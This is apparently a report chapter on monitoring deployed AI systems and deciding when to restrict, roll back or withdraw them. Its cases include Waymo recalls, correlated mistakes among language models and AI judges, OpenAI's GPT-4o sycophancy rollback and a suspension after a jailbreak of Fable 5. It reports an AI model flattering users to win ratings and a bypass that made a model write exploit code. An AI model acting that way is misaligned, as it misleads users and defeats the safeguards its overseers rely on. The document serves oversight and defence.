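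Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The district complained of five violations after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours each school day, when children were travelling. Waymo declined because it considered the fix sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Waymo filed a formal recall in December.

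*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total number of passes rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January. The old pace would have added about 12 in those eight weeks rather than 5, but schools were closed for part of the time. If they were open for six weeks, the old pace would have added 9, and a count of 5 or fewer would occur by chance about one time in nine. The fix may have helped, but these figures can't establish that it did.

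At least one later pass had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software fix for the August defect would not have prevented this. Because the count of illegal passes combined at least two problems, it could stay above zero even if Waymo had completely solved one of them.

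Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says its updated cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and that may be true. But that is a poor reason to leave a shared defect in place when one good update can correct it in thousands of cars.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). In a similar case that month, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, but had no final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix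 Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

### Different models, similar mistakes

An organisation might use models from different companies to avoid shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

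When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and basic designs were different.

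Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is counted as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often to accurate models. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs with people's ratings.

They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an applicant who is wrong for the job should rank low with every model. The rest of the gap makes applying elsewhere a weaker safeguard against one model's mistake than it seems.

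Shared mistakes also distort monitoring by AI judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key, using 8,707 questions. They measured how similar each model was to its judge with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the two agree, taking into account how confident they are, and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

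Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because good models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. If the clinics replaced their AI with one more like the judge, the measured failure rate could fall even though the new AI failed just as often.

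Newer models have replaced those in both studies. But both studies found that more capable models shared more mistakes, so there is little reason to expect today's models to make mistakes more independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing a monitor from a different family of models helps. They paired 15 models from five families, had both members of each pair judge the same claims, and used linear probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The chance that both accept a false claim is

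P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With one type of probe, pairing across families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. Suppose the clinics' AI and its monitor each overlook 10 of every 100 emergencies. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook the same emergency only once in every 100. With ρ at 0.36, both overlook 4.2 in every 100, and with ρ at 0.26, 3.3. A monitor from the same family that overlooked only 5 in every 100 would reduce the shared misses to 2.9, even with ρ still at 0.36. The clinics should therefore give the monitor's accuracy priority over its family.

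### Remedies and what they cost

The clinics can also count causes, by entering each batch of misses as one event on a second CUSUM chart. This brings false alarms back to the planned rate but delays detection. If batches became twice as frequent, the chart would take about 180 days to detect the change, and the AI would miss 180 more emergencies in that time than it would have at the old rate. Both figures are ten times those for independent misses.

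Somebody also has to decide which misses share a cause, and a manager who wants fewer alarms might merge unrelated misses. The second chart can't detect a change in the size of the batches, so the clinics still need the first.

A staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach. Suppose the clinics give a new version a random 5% of messages for ten days, and stop the release if it misses three or more emergencies. A version as good as the old one would fail this test about 1% of the time. One that missed ten times as many emergencies would fail 88% of the time. It would cause about 4.5 additional misses during the test, compared with 90 in ten days of full release. But a version that doubled the misses would fail only 8% of the time.

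Staged releases delay good updates too. If the new version would have halved the misses, the ten-day wait leads to about five missed emergencies that an immediate release would have prevented. A stage also tests only the conditions that occur during it. Waymo's August release took several weeks to reach most of its cars, and the first failure the company attributes to it came after that.

Another option is to limit how much depends on one system at the same time. If two unrelated AIs each sorted half the messages, and each caused a batch of five misses every ten days, the average would still be one miss a day, but the variance would fall from 10 to 5. Such a limit is worthwhile only when failures do more harm if they happen together. Ten patients whom the AI misses on the same day may be no worse off than ten whom it misses over ten days, but hundreds of cars stalled at once can close roads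 that a single stalled car would not.

Waymo could cap the number of cars in an area at what its remote staff could handle in an outage. The cap would reduce driverless rides and probably increase injuries on ordinary days. At the crash rates given earlier, every million miles that moved from Waymo's cars to average human drivers would mean about three more injury-causing crashes. Hiring more remote staff would avoid both problems, but the extra staff would have little to do most of the time.

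Using different models brings a modest gain, but it requires paying for a second contract and can increase the number of missed emergencies. If the second-best AI misses 12 emergencies per 100,000 messages instead of 10, giving it half the work leads to about 37 more misses a year. Adding more monitors also has limits. Research that Gorbett and colleagues cite found that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two independent judges would. Nurses who read a random sample are slower, but they are less likely to miss the same things as a language model.

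The clinics can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They could ask two monitors whether a message describes an emergency, and separately whether it describes something that can wait. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. This check doubles the number of questions, and it can't detect a message that both monitors confidently put in the wrong category. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by two models' written answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes.

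Finally, an organisation can test its monitoring by deliberately creating the shared condition. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the power cut, Philip Koopman, who wrote the driverless-car safety standard, argued that regulators should require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo could simulate hundreds of cars sending requests for help at once while the fire department calls the hotline. A simulation takes engineers' time and covers only the disasters that somebody has imagined.

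The clinics could replay messages from a bad winter at three times the normal speed, or switch the AI off for an hour and have nurses sort the 400 or so messages that arrive. Switching off the AI puts some patients at risk, so that drill is safest on a quiet Sunday with extra nurses on duty. But the result would then overstate how well the clinics would cope on a Monday morning, when they are busiest and have no nurses to spare.

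## Responding to an alarm: restrict, roll back or withdraw

Suppose the clinics' supplier installs a new version of the AI on a Monday. Over the next four days the hospitals report 4, 5, 3 and 4 missed emergencies, when the clinics expect one a day. The total on the CUSUM chart passes the threshold of 6.9, reaching 7.1, and sets off the alarm. The staff on duty now have to confirm that the signal is real, limit the harm while they investigate, recalculate the margin and choose a response. If they take work away from the AI, they also need a fallback to do it and a rule for when to give the work back.

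### Confirming, containing and comparing

An AI that was working normally would have 16 or more misses in about one of every 200,000 four-day periods, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. But the count could be wrong. A hospital may have sent a month of records at once, or a new reviewer may be counting cases that the last one left out. Emergencies may also have become more common. The clinics can check all of this in an afternoon if they have kept the date of each message and a written definition of a miss.

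Containment should start before those checks are finished, provided it takes little staff time. About 200 low-priority messages a day mention the chest, breathing, bleeding or fainting, and these used to include 8 in every 10 of the emergencies the AI missed. At a minute each, nurses can reread them in under four hours. If the new misses follow the old pattern and the nurses recognise four in five of the emergencies they reread, the number missed falls from 4 a day to about 1.4. If the update has damaged something else, such as the AI's handling of Spanish, and none of the three additional misses a day mentions any of those terms, about 3.4 emergencies a day are still missed after rereading.

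The holdback can't help this quickly, because in four days the nurses sort only 2,000 held-back messages and would miss 0.4 emergencies among them on average. A replay takes an hour. The clinics run 200 old messages that turned out to be emergencies through both versions of the AI. The new version misses 80 and the previous one misses 20, which shows that the update caused the problem. If both had missed 20, a rise in emergencies would be the more likely explanation, and dropping the AI would make things worse.

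The clinics can now compare their options:

| Option | Missed emergencies a day | Messages that nurses have to sort or reread |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 4 | None |
| Keep it and reread the 200 messages | 1.4 to 3.4 | 200 |
| Give the sorting back to the nurses | 2 | 10,000 |
| Return to the previous version | 1 | None |

The rollback is clearly best here, as long as the supplier still offers the previous version and the update did not also fix a security hole.

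### Restrictions short of a shutdown

The idea of preparing a range of responses for advanced AI models owes much to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, who adapted the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They sorted the responses into five groups, from limits on particular users to full withdrawal. The last column applies them to the clinics:

| Group | What a developer might do | What the clinics might do |
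|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Use the AI only at sites where it still works well |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests an hour | Give the AI only as many messages as nurses can recheck |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or stop users from fine-tuning the model | Let the AI mark messages as urgent, but have nurses read all the rest |
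| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut off the model's tools | Keep messages about small children away from the AI |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power it off or destroy it | Have nurses sort everything |

A developer can combine these responses, for example by giving approved hospitals the full model and everyone else a version without tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that the responses depend on thresholds and continuous logging. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. This fits the earlier calculation of how sure a developer should be before switching.

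Some responses have to be automatic because people are too slow. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen also has to act before anyone can review the case, since the harm may be done once the user has read them. But automatic rules cover only the failures people anticipated, so the framework also lets people act when no threshold has been crossed.

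A rollback can fail if the older version shares the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing earlier versions too when nobody knows whether they are safer. The clinics' replay showed whether the older version was safer with respect to one fault, but it would not reveal a weakness that both versions had.

### The fallback and the terms of return

If the supplier has retired the previous version, the fallback is for nurses to sort the messages. At a minute a message, sorting a day's 10,000 messages takes 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The 5% holdback keeps only about one nurse busy. With five nurses, the clinics could sort 2,400 messages a day, and the other 7,600 would join a backlog where an emergency might go unread for days. An organisation with too few nurses to take over would do better to keep the damaged AI, have nurses reread the riskiest messages and hire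 people quickly.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into contracts. When a developer is about to withdraw a model, it should first notify customers whose work is critical to safety. But for a decision such as launching a nuclear weapon, they suggest that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

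The clinics should set the conditions for returning the AI to use before they see the repaired version, for the same reason that they set the alarm threshold in advance. Suppose they require the supplier to explain the cause of the fault, then test the repaired AI on 300 emergencies that the supplier has never seen. The AI passes if it misses no more than 42. A fully repaired AI, which misses one emergency in ten, would pass about 99% of the time. A half-repaired one that misses one in five would pass less than 1% of the time. Testing only the 16 messages that revealed the fault would be a much weaker check, because the supplier could correct the AI's responses to those messages without fixing the cause.

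A system that passes the test should return in stages, since a replay can't reproduce everything that happens in use. Drug trials have a similar procedure. When a volunteer in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended restarting, restarting slowly with more tests, or staying stopped, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this process can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

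### Why organisations are slow to reverse

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that hardly anyone depended on either. A model that has been on sale for a year may be built into thousands of other products, and switching it off can break them. Some customers will switch permanently to a competitor, and others may sue if their contracts promise a minimum level of service. Developers can write exceptions into those contracts to limit what they owe, but customers' products can still stop working.

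The costs and benefits of withdrawal also fall on different people. Suppose the clinics' supplier earns 5p a message from 50 similar customers. Withdrawing the AI costs it £25,000 a day, which appears in its accounts at once. Leaving the damaged version in place leads to about 150 more missed emergencies a day, which harm patients and which the supplier may not hear about for weeks. O'Brien and colleagues mention one remedy, a mutual insurance fund like those in shipping, from which developers could recover part of their losses after withdrawing a model. The fund would need rules to stop careless members from relying on everyone else's contributions.

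Withdrawing a model has further drawbacks if a competitor keeps selling a similar one. The developer loses customers, and people who wanted to misuse its model may switch to the competitor's. This is a reason to tell other developers about a fault their models may share, although they have little reason to act on it if they are gaining customers.

Someone other than the manager who approved a release should decide whether to reverse it. Withdrawal looks like an admission that the approval was wrong, and the manager probably also knows the best arguments for the system. The person deciding should still hear those arguments from the manager.

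Restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a model does not work once people have downloaded or stolen its weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework. Releasing an open model is close to a final decision, so the evidence for releasing it should be stronger.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. After the update, the model began to flatter people and agree with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the decision in much more detail.

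Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, though the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

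The updated model scored higher than the previous version, but the measure was unreliable. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users also relied partly on those ratings. The model therefore did well in the trial because it had learned to win users' approval. The testers had no figures to counter this result, but their judgement did not depend on the ratings.

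The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Neither account mentions a threshold that forced a response. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

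OpenAI could roll back this quickly because it had replaced the earlier version only days before and could still restore it. Public pressure may also have helped. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the flattery "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

OpenAI changed the conditions for releasing later updates, but did not set terms for the same update to return. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. The second promise is the most important because it allows OpenAI to act on qualitative signals, and the new tests may not cover the next fault either.

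### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*).

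Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how a restriction on some users led to a complete withdrawal. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using this bypass, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find these vulnerabilities too, and that all eight models it tested could produce the demonstration. On this evidence, the reported bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

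Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The tests also address only part of the government's stated reasons. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) linked the order to reported ways around the safeguards. But in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the concerns, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. If officials doubted that Anthropic would deal properly with the next bypass, showing that this one was harmless would not reassure them. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it.

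The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. As an invented example, if 10 of every million coding requests used the technique and the new classifier wrongly blocked an additional 0.1% of the rest, it would stop about 10 attempts and block about 1,000 more ordinary requests. Fable 5 users whose requests are blocked get an answer from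 Opus 4.8 instead, so a wrongly blocked user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so it may provide the information the classifier was meant to block unless its own safeguards stop the request.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. If so, the suspension probably did more to repair trust between the company and the government than to reduce the danger from this bypass.

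Anthropic also argued that governments and developers lacked a common standard for deciding how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft one, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which it works.
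- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs.
- Discoverability is how easily somebody could obtain the technique.

The June bypass would score low on capability gain by Anthropic's tests, and the company regarded it as minor. Anthropic did not explain how it would combine the four scores, and the method can greatly change the result. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak scores 0 on capability gain but 3 on the others because it is broad, easy and already on the internet. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, which looks serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying fits this case better, because a technique that adds no capability adds little harm however many people know it.

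The score for capability gain is a marginal measure, so it also falls when a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. A developer should therefore record the model's own capability beside the score, and recalculate the score when the alternatives change. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

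### Waymo's cars leave the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that construction crews had closed. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

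Waymo had stopped freeway rides after similar incidents in May, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A passenger had posted an account of one such ride, in which the car drove through cones and away from the police. Waymo updated the software and began to bring back freeway rides in late July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. About fourteen weeks later, the three cars drove into the closure on Route 101.

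KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV pointed to the failure of those earlier restrictions and corrections. This reasoning was sound even without a crash rate, because the July return depended on the claim that the cars could now handle closed lanes, and the new incidents contradicted that claim. The incidents are weaker evidence of how often the cars fail. Three cars entering one closure probably had the same cause, so they should count as one event, and nobody has published how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly.

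Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it does not help here. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also says that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on older versions. Outsiders have no published figures to check whether the cars are safer than people on freeways overall, though they might be. Construction workers also bear a risk while getting little of the benefit.

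The response closely matched the evidence. Waymo could still drive on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week across its markets, and could test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, although the order did not require this. California went further in an earlier case, when another company, Cruise, lost both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

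The bar lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and the DMV gave no timetable. Judging whether the action was effective requires a target failure rate. If Waymo had to show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they meet, the rule of three would require 3,000 closures without a failure. Cars with specialists on board can collect that evidence, but only if Waymo also counts the times when the specialist took over before the car could go wrong, and simulates what the car would have done next. Similar closures provide less evidence than varied ones, so the sample should include unusual layouts and night work.

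### When one finding comes before the measurement

None of these three reversals began with a measured fall in the margin. OpenAI withdrew its update despite favourable figures. The US government acted on a report about one bypass, and Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models only afterwards. California acted on a few incidents, without an incident rate or a comparison with human drivers.

People outside the developer also played a large part in each case. Users' complaints contributed to the GPT-4o rollback, researchers at another company found the bypass, and video of the Waymo car and the patrol cars spread widely before the public knew of the order. OpenAI's testers are a partial exception because they had sensed the problem before the release, but the company overruled them.

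Three famous cases are a poor sample, because rollbacks prompted by routine monitoring rarely make the news. The vaccine monitors described earlier changed official advice after measuring a doubling of risk, and terfenadine left the market after a better drug arrived. Those products had standing surveillance systems or regulators that compared alternatives. AI developers have less of either, so single findings may play a smaller role as their monitoring improves. Such findings are unlikely to disappear, because outsiders will keep trying things that no developer has thought of.

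An organisation should therefore plan how it will quickly measure how often a reported failure occurs. Suppose a nurse reports that the AI marked the message "my arm feels heavy" as low priority when the patient was having a heart attack. The AI misses about one emergency a day, so one more miss is almost no evidence that the rate has changed. But the clinics can write 50 variations of the message and run them through the new version, the previous version and a competitor's AI. If the new version fails on 45 and the others on 5 each, the new version has a fault that needs fixing that day. If all three fail on 45, switching to either of the others won't help, and nurses should read every message about arms until there is a fix.

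To do this within hours, the clinics have to keep the old version running, hold a contract for the competitor's AI and know who will write the messages. Anthropic could have shortened its argument with the government if it had similarly kept weaker models ready for comparison, although that alone might not have ended the suspension. It has since begun to set up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and has launched a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

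The other preparation is to build narrow controls in advance. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways alone because the cars can operate without them, but Anthropic could not apply a limit by nationality. The clinics should check now whether they can switch off the AI for one language, one site or one kind of message. If they can't, a fault in one of these may force them to switch it off for everyone.

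Organisations risk overreacting to vivid cases. Three cars in a work zone get more television coverage than a slow rise in missed emergencies, and an organisation that responds to every viral video will neglect failures that nobody films. A sensible compromise is to let a single credible finding trigger containment and a prompt comparison, but to require that comparison before a lasting withdrawal unless the finding shows that an absolute limit has been broken.

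### Who can stop a deployment

O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to withdraw a system, but they say an organisation has to decide how much to automate, how many people can act, and how firmly the plan binds those in charge. As examples of giving many people the power to act, they cite the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop it, and Amazon's support staff, who can remove a product from sale after reports of defects. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model misbehaves while the chief executive is asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts it down at 5 a.m. without waiting for permission.

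Letting more people stop an AI leads to more false stops, but these can do little harm if they are short. Suppose any senior nurse can pause the clinics' AI for four hours, with enough colleagues on duty to take over. About 1,700 messages arrive in that time. If the AI was working properly, the nurses miss about 0.17 more emergencies than it would have. The damaged version misses 2 more emergencies a day than the nurses would. A dozen mistaken pauses therefore do about as much harm as leaving the damaged version running for one extra day.

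Restarting the AI should be harder than pausing it. The clinics could let the head of clinical safety extend a pause alone, but require a second signature from somebody with no stake in the AI to end one. People who pause the AI also need protection from blame when they are wrong, or they will soon stop doing it.

The clinics can stop only their own use of the AI. The supplier can withdraw it from all its customers and usually knows most about the fault, but it also loses the most money. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, and it may hold intelligence that it can't share. But it can also act on weak evidence, or for reasons that have little to do with the margin. The order on Fable 5 took effect before Anthropic had tested whether weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has since called for government involvement to follow a durable, transparent process.

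A newer option is for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have brought some in since October 2026. How useful this is depends largely on what the evaluators may see and publish. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's review of its risk report, described earlier. It did not, but a company with that power has less reason to fear a critical review.

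These evaluators may see a problem months before an outsider could, and a company will find it harder to ignore a warning that it knows they may publish. But their right to look and publish doesn't let them stop a deployment. A regulator's examiner inside a bank can call on the regulator's powers, while evaluators invited by a company depend on an arrangement that the company could presumably decline to renew. Their reports may also come too late. OpenAI released and reversed its GPT-4o update within a week, so a report published a month later would have been useful only for the next update.

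Giving the evaluators a veto would solve part of this, but they would then share responsibility for every release they allowed and have a reason to defend it. They might also stop too many systems, since it is users who lose out when a good one is stopped. Evaluators are probably most valuable when they have no part in the decision.

A power to force a decision would keep most of that independence. If an embedded evaluator reported that a listed condition had failed, the company would have to reply in writing within, say, 48 hours. If it missed the deadline, an agreed restriction would begin automatically. The company could still decide to continue the deployment, but a named executive would have to give reasons, which the evaluator could publish. For the clinics, a patient representative or a doctor from another hospital could have the same power, provided they can see the misses as they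 come in and not only the manager's summary.

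## What laws and regulators require

The clinics have chosen their own thresholds and responses up to this point, but the law makes some of these choices for them. What it requires depends on where the clinics are and whether a regulator treats their AI as a medical device, a high-risk system or neither. The table compares the main regimes:

| Regime | What somebody must watch | Deadlines for reporting incidents | What obliges somebody to stop | Who can order withdrawal |
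|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Performance and compliance throughout the system's life | 2, 10 or 15 days | A breach of the Act, or an unacceptable risk | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU code of practice (most advanced models) | The model's capabilities, tendencies and effects | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The company's own finding that the risk is unacceptable | European Commission |
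| California's SB 53 (most advanced models) | Catastrophic risks, under a framework that the company writes | 24 hours or 15 days | Only the company's own framework | Nobody |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | Performance and adverse effects of high-impact AI | None | Failure to follow the minimum practices | The agency itself |
| FDA rules (AI medical devices) | Complaints, deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | 5 working days or 30 days | An FDA order, though most recalls are voluntary | FDA |
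| US rules for driverless cars (in California) | Crashes and safety defects | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | A safety defect, or the loss of a permit | NHTSA and the state |

### Which European duties apply now

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 72, in the European Commission's current text, the supplier of a high-risk system must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 20, if a supplier has reason to think that the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

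Under Article 26, users must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and suspend it if they have reason to think it may present a risk as defined in the Act. They must also keep its logs for at least six months. This minimum is short, given that Anthropic discovered one of its January incidents only in August, in transcripts it had kept.

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 20 and 26 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards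 bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

Articles 72, 73 and 79 cover monitoring, incident reports and the powers of national authorities. They are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems, so suppliers probably have little to do under either article before December 2027. Article 79 covers any AI system, so an authority can already use it against, for example, a system that the Act bans.

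The clinics' AI would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for emergency patient triage. Its supplier would then have to comply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI were a medical device that needed outside certification.

The Act exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit can go on selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

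Supporters of such exemptions usually argue that companies should not have to redesign products that were legal when they sold them. That is a reasonable argument for exempting those products from design requirements, but a weak one for exempting them from monitoring, because a deployment can stop being justified even if the system stays the same. The exemption also gives the clinics' supplier a reason to delay a major improvement, since the improved version would have to meet every requirement.

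The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by recalling a model, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most large developers have chosen to comply through the voluntary code of practice, but Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Companies outside the code have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

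Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for patterns of misuse. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

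A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This gives them a stronger right to publish than the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have, since those companies can redact some of what their evaluators write. However, the code requires only an "adequate number" of evaluators and doesn't define "adequate".

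### How fast companies must report

Article 73 of the AI Act gives a supplier at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The supplier must report sooner if it has established that its system probably caused the harm. Until it has told the authority, it must not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause. If the clinics' supplier rolled the AI back, it would therefore be wise to keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

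Suppliers of medical devices already report deaths and injuries under separate EU rules, so Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

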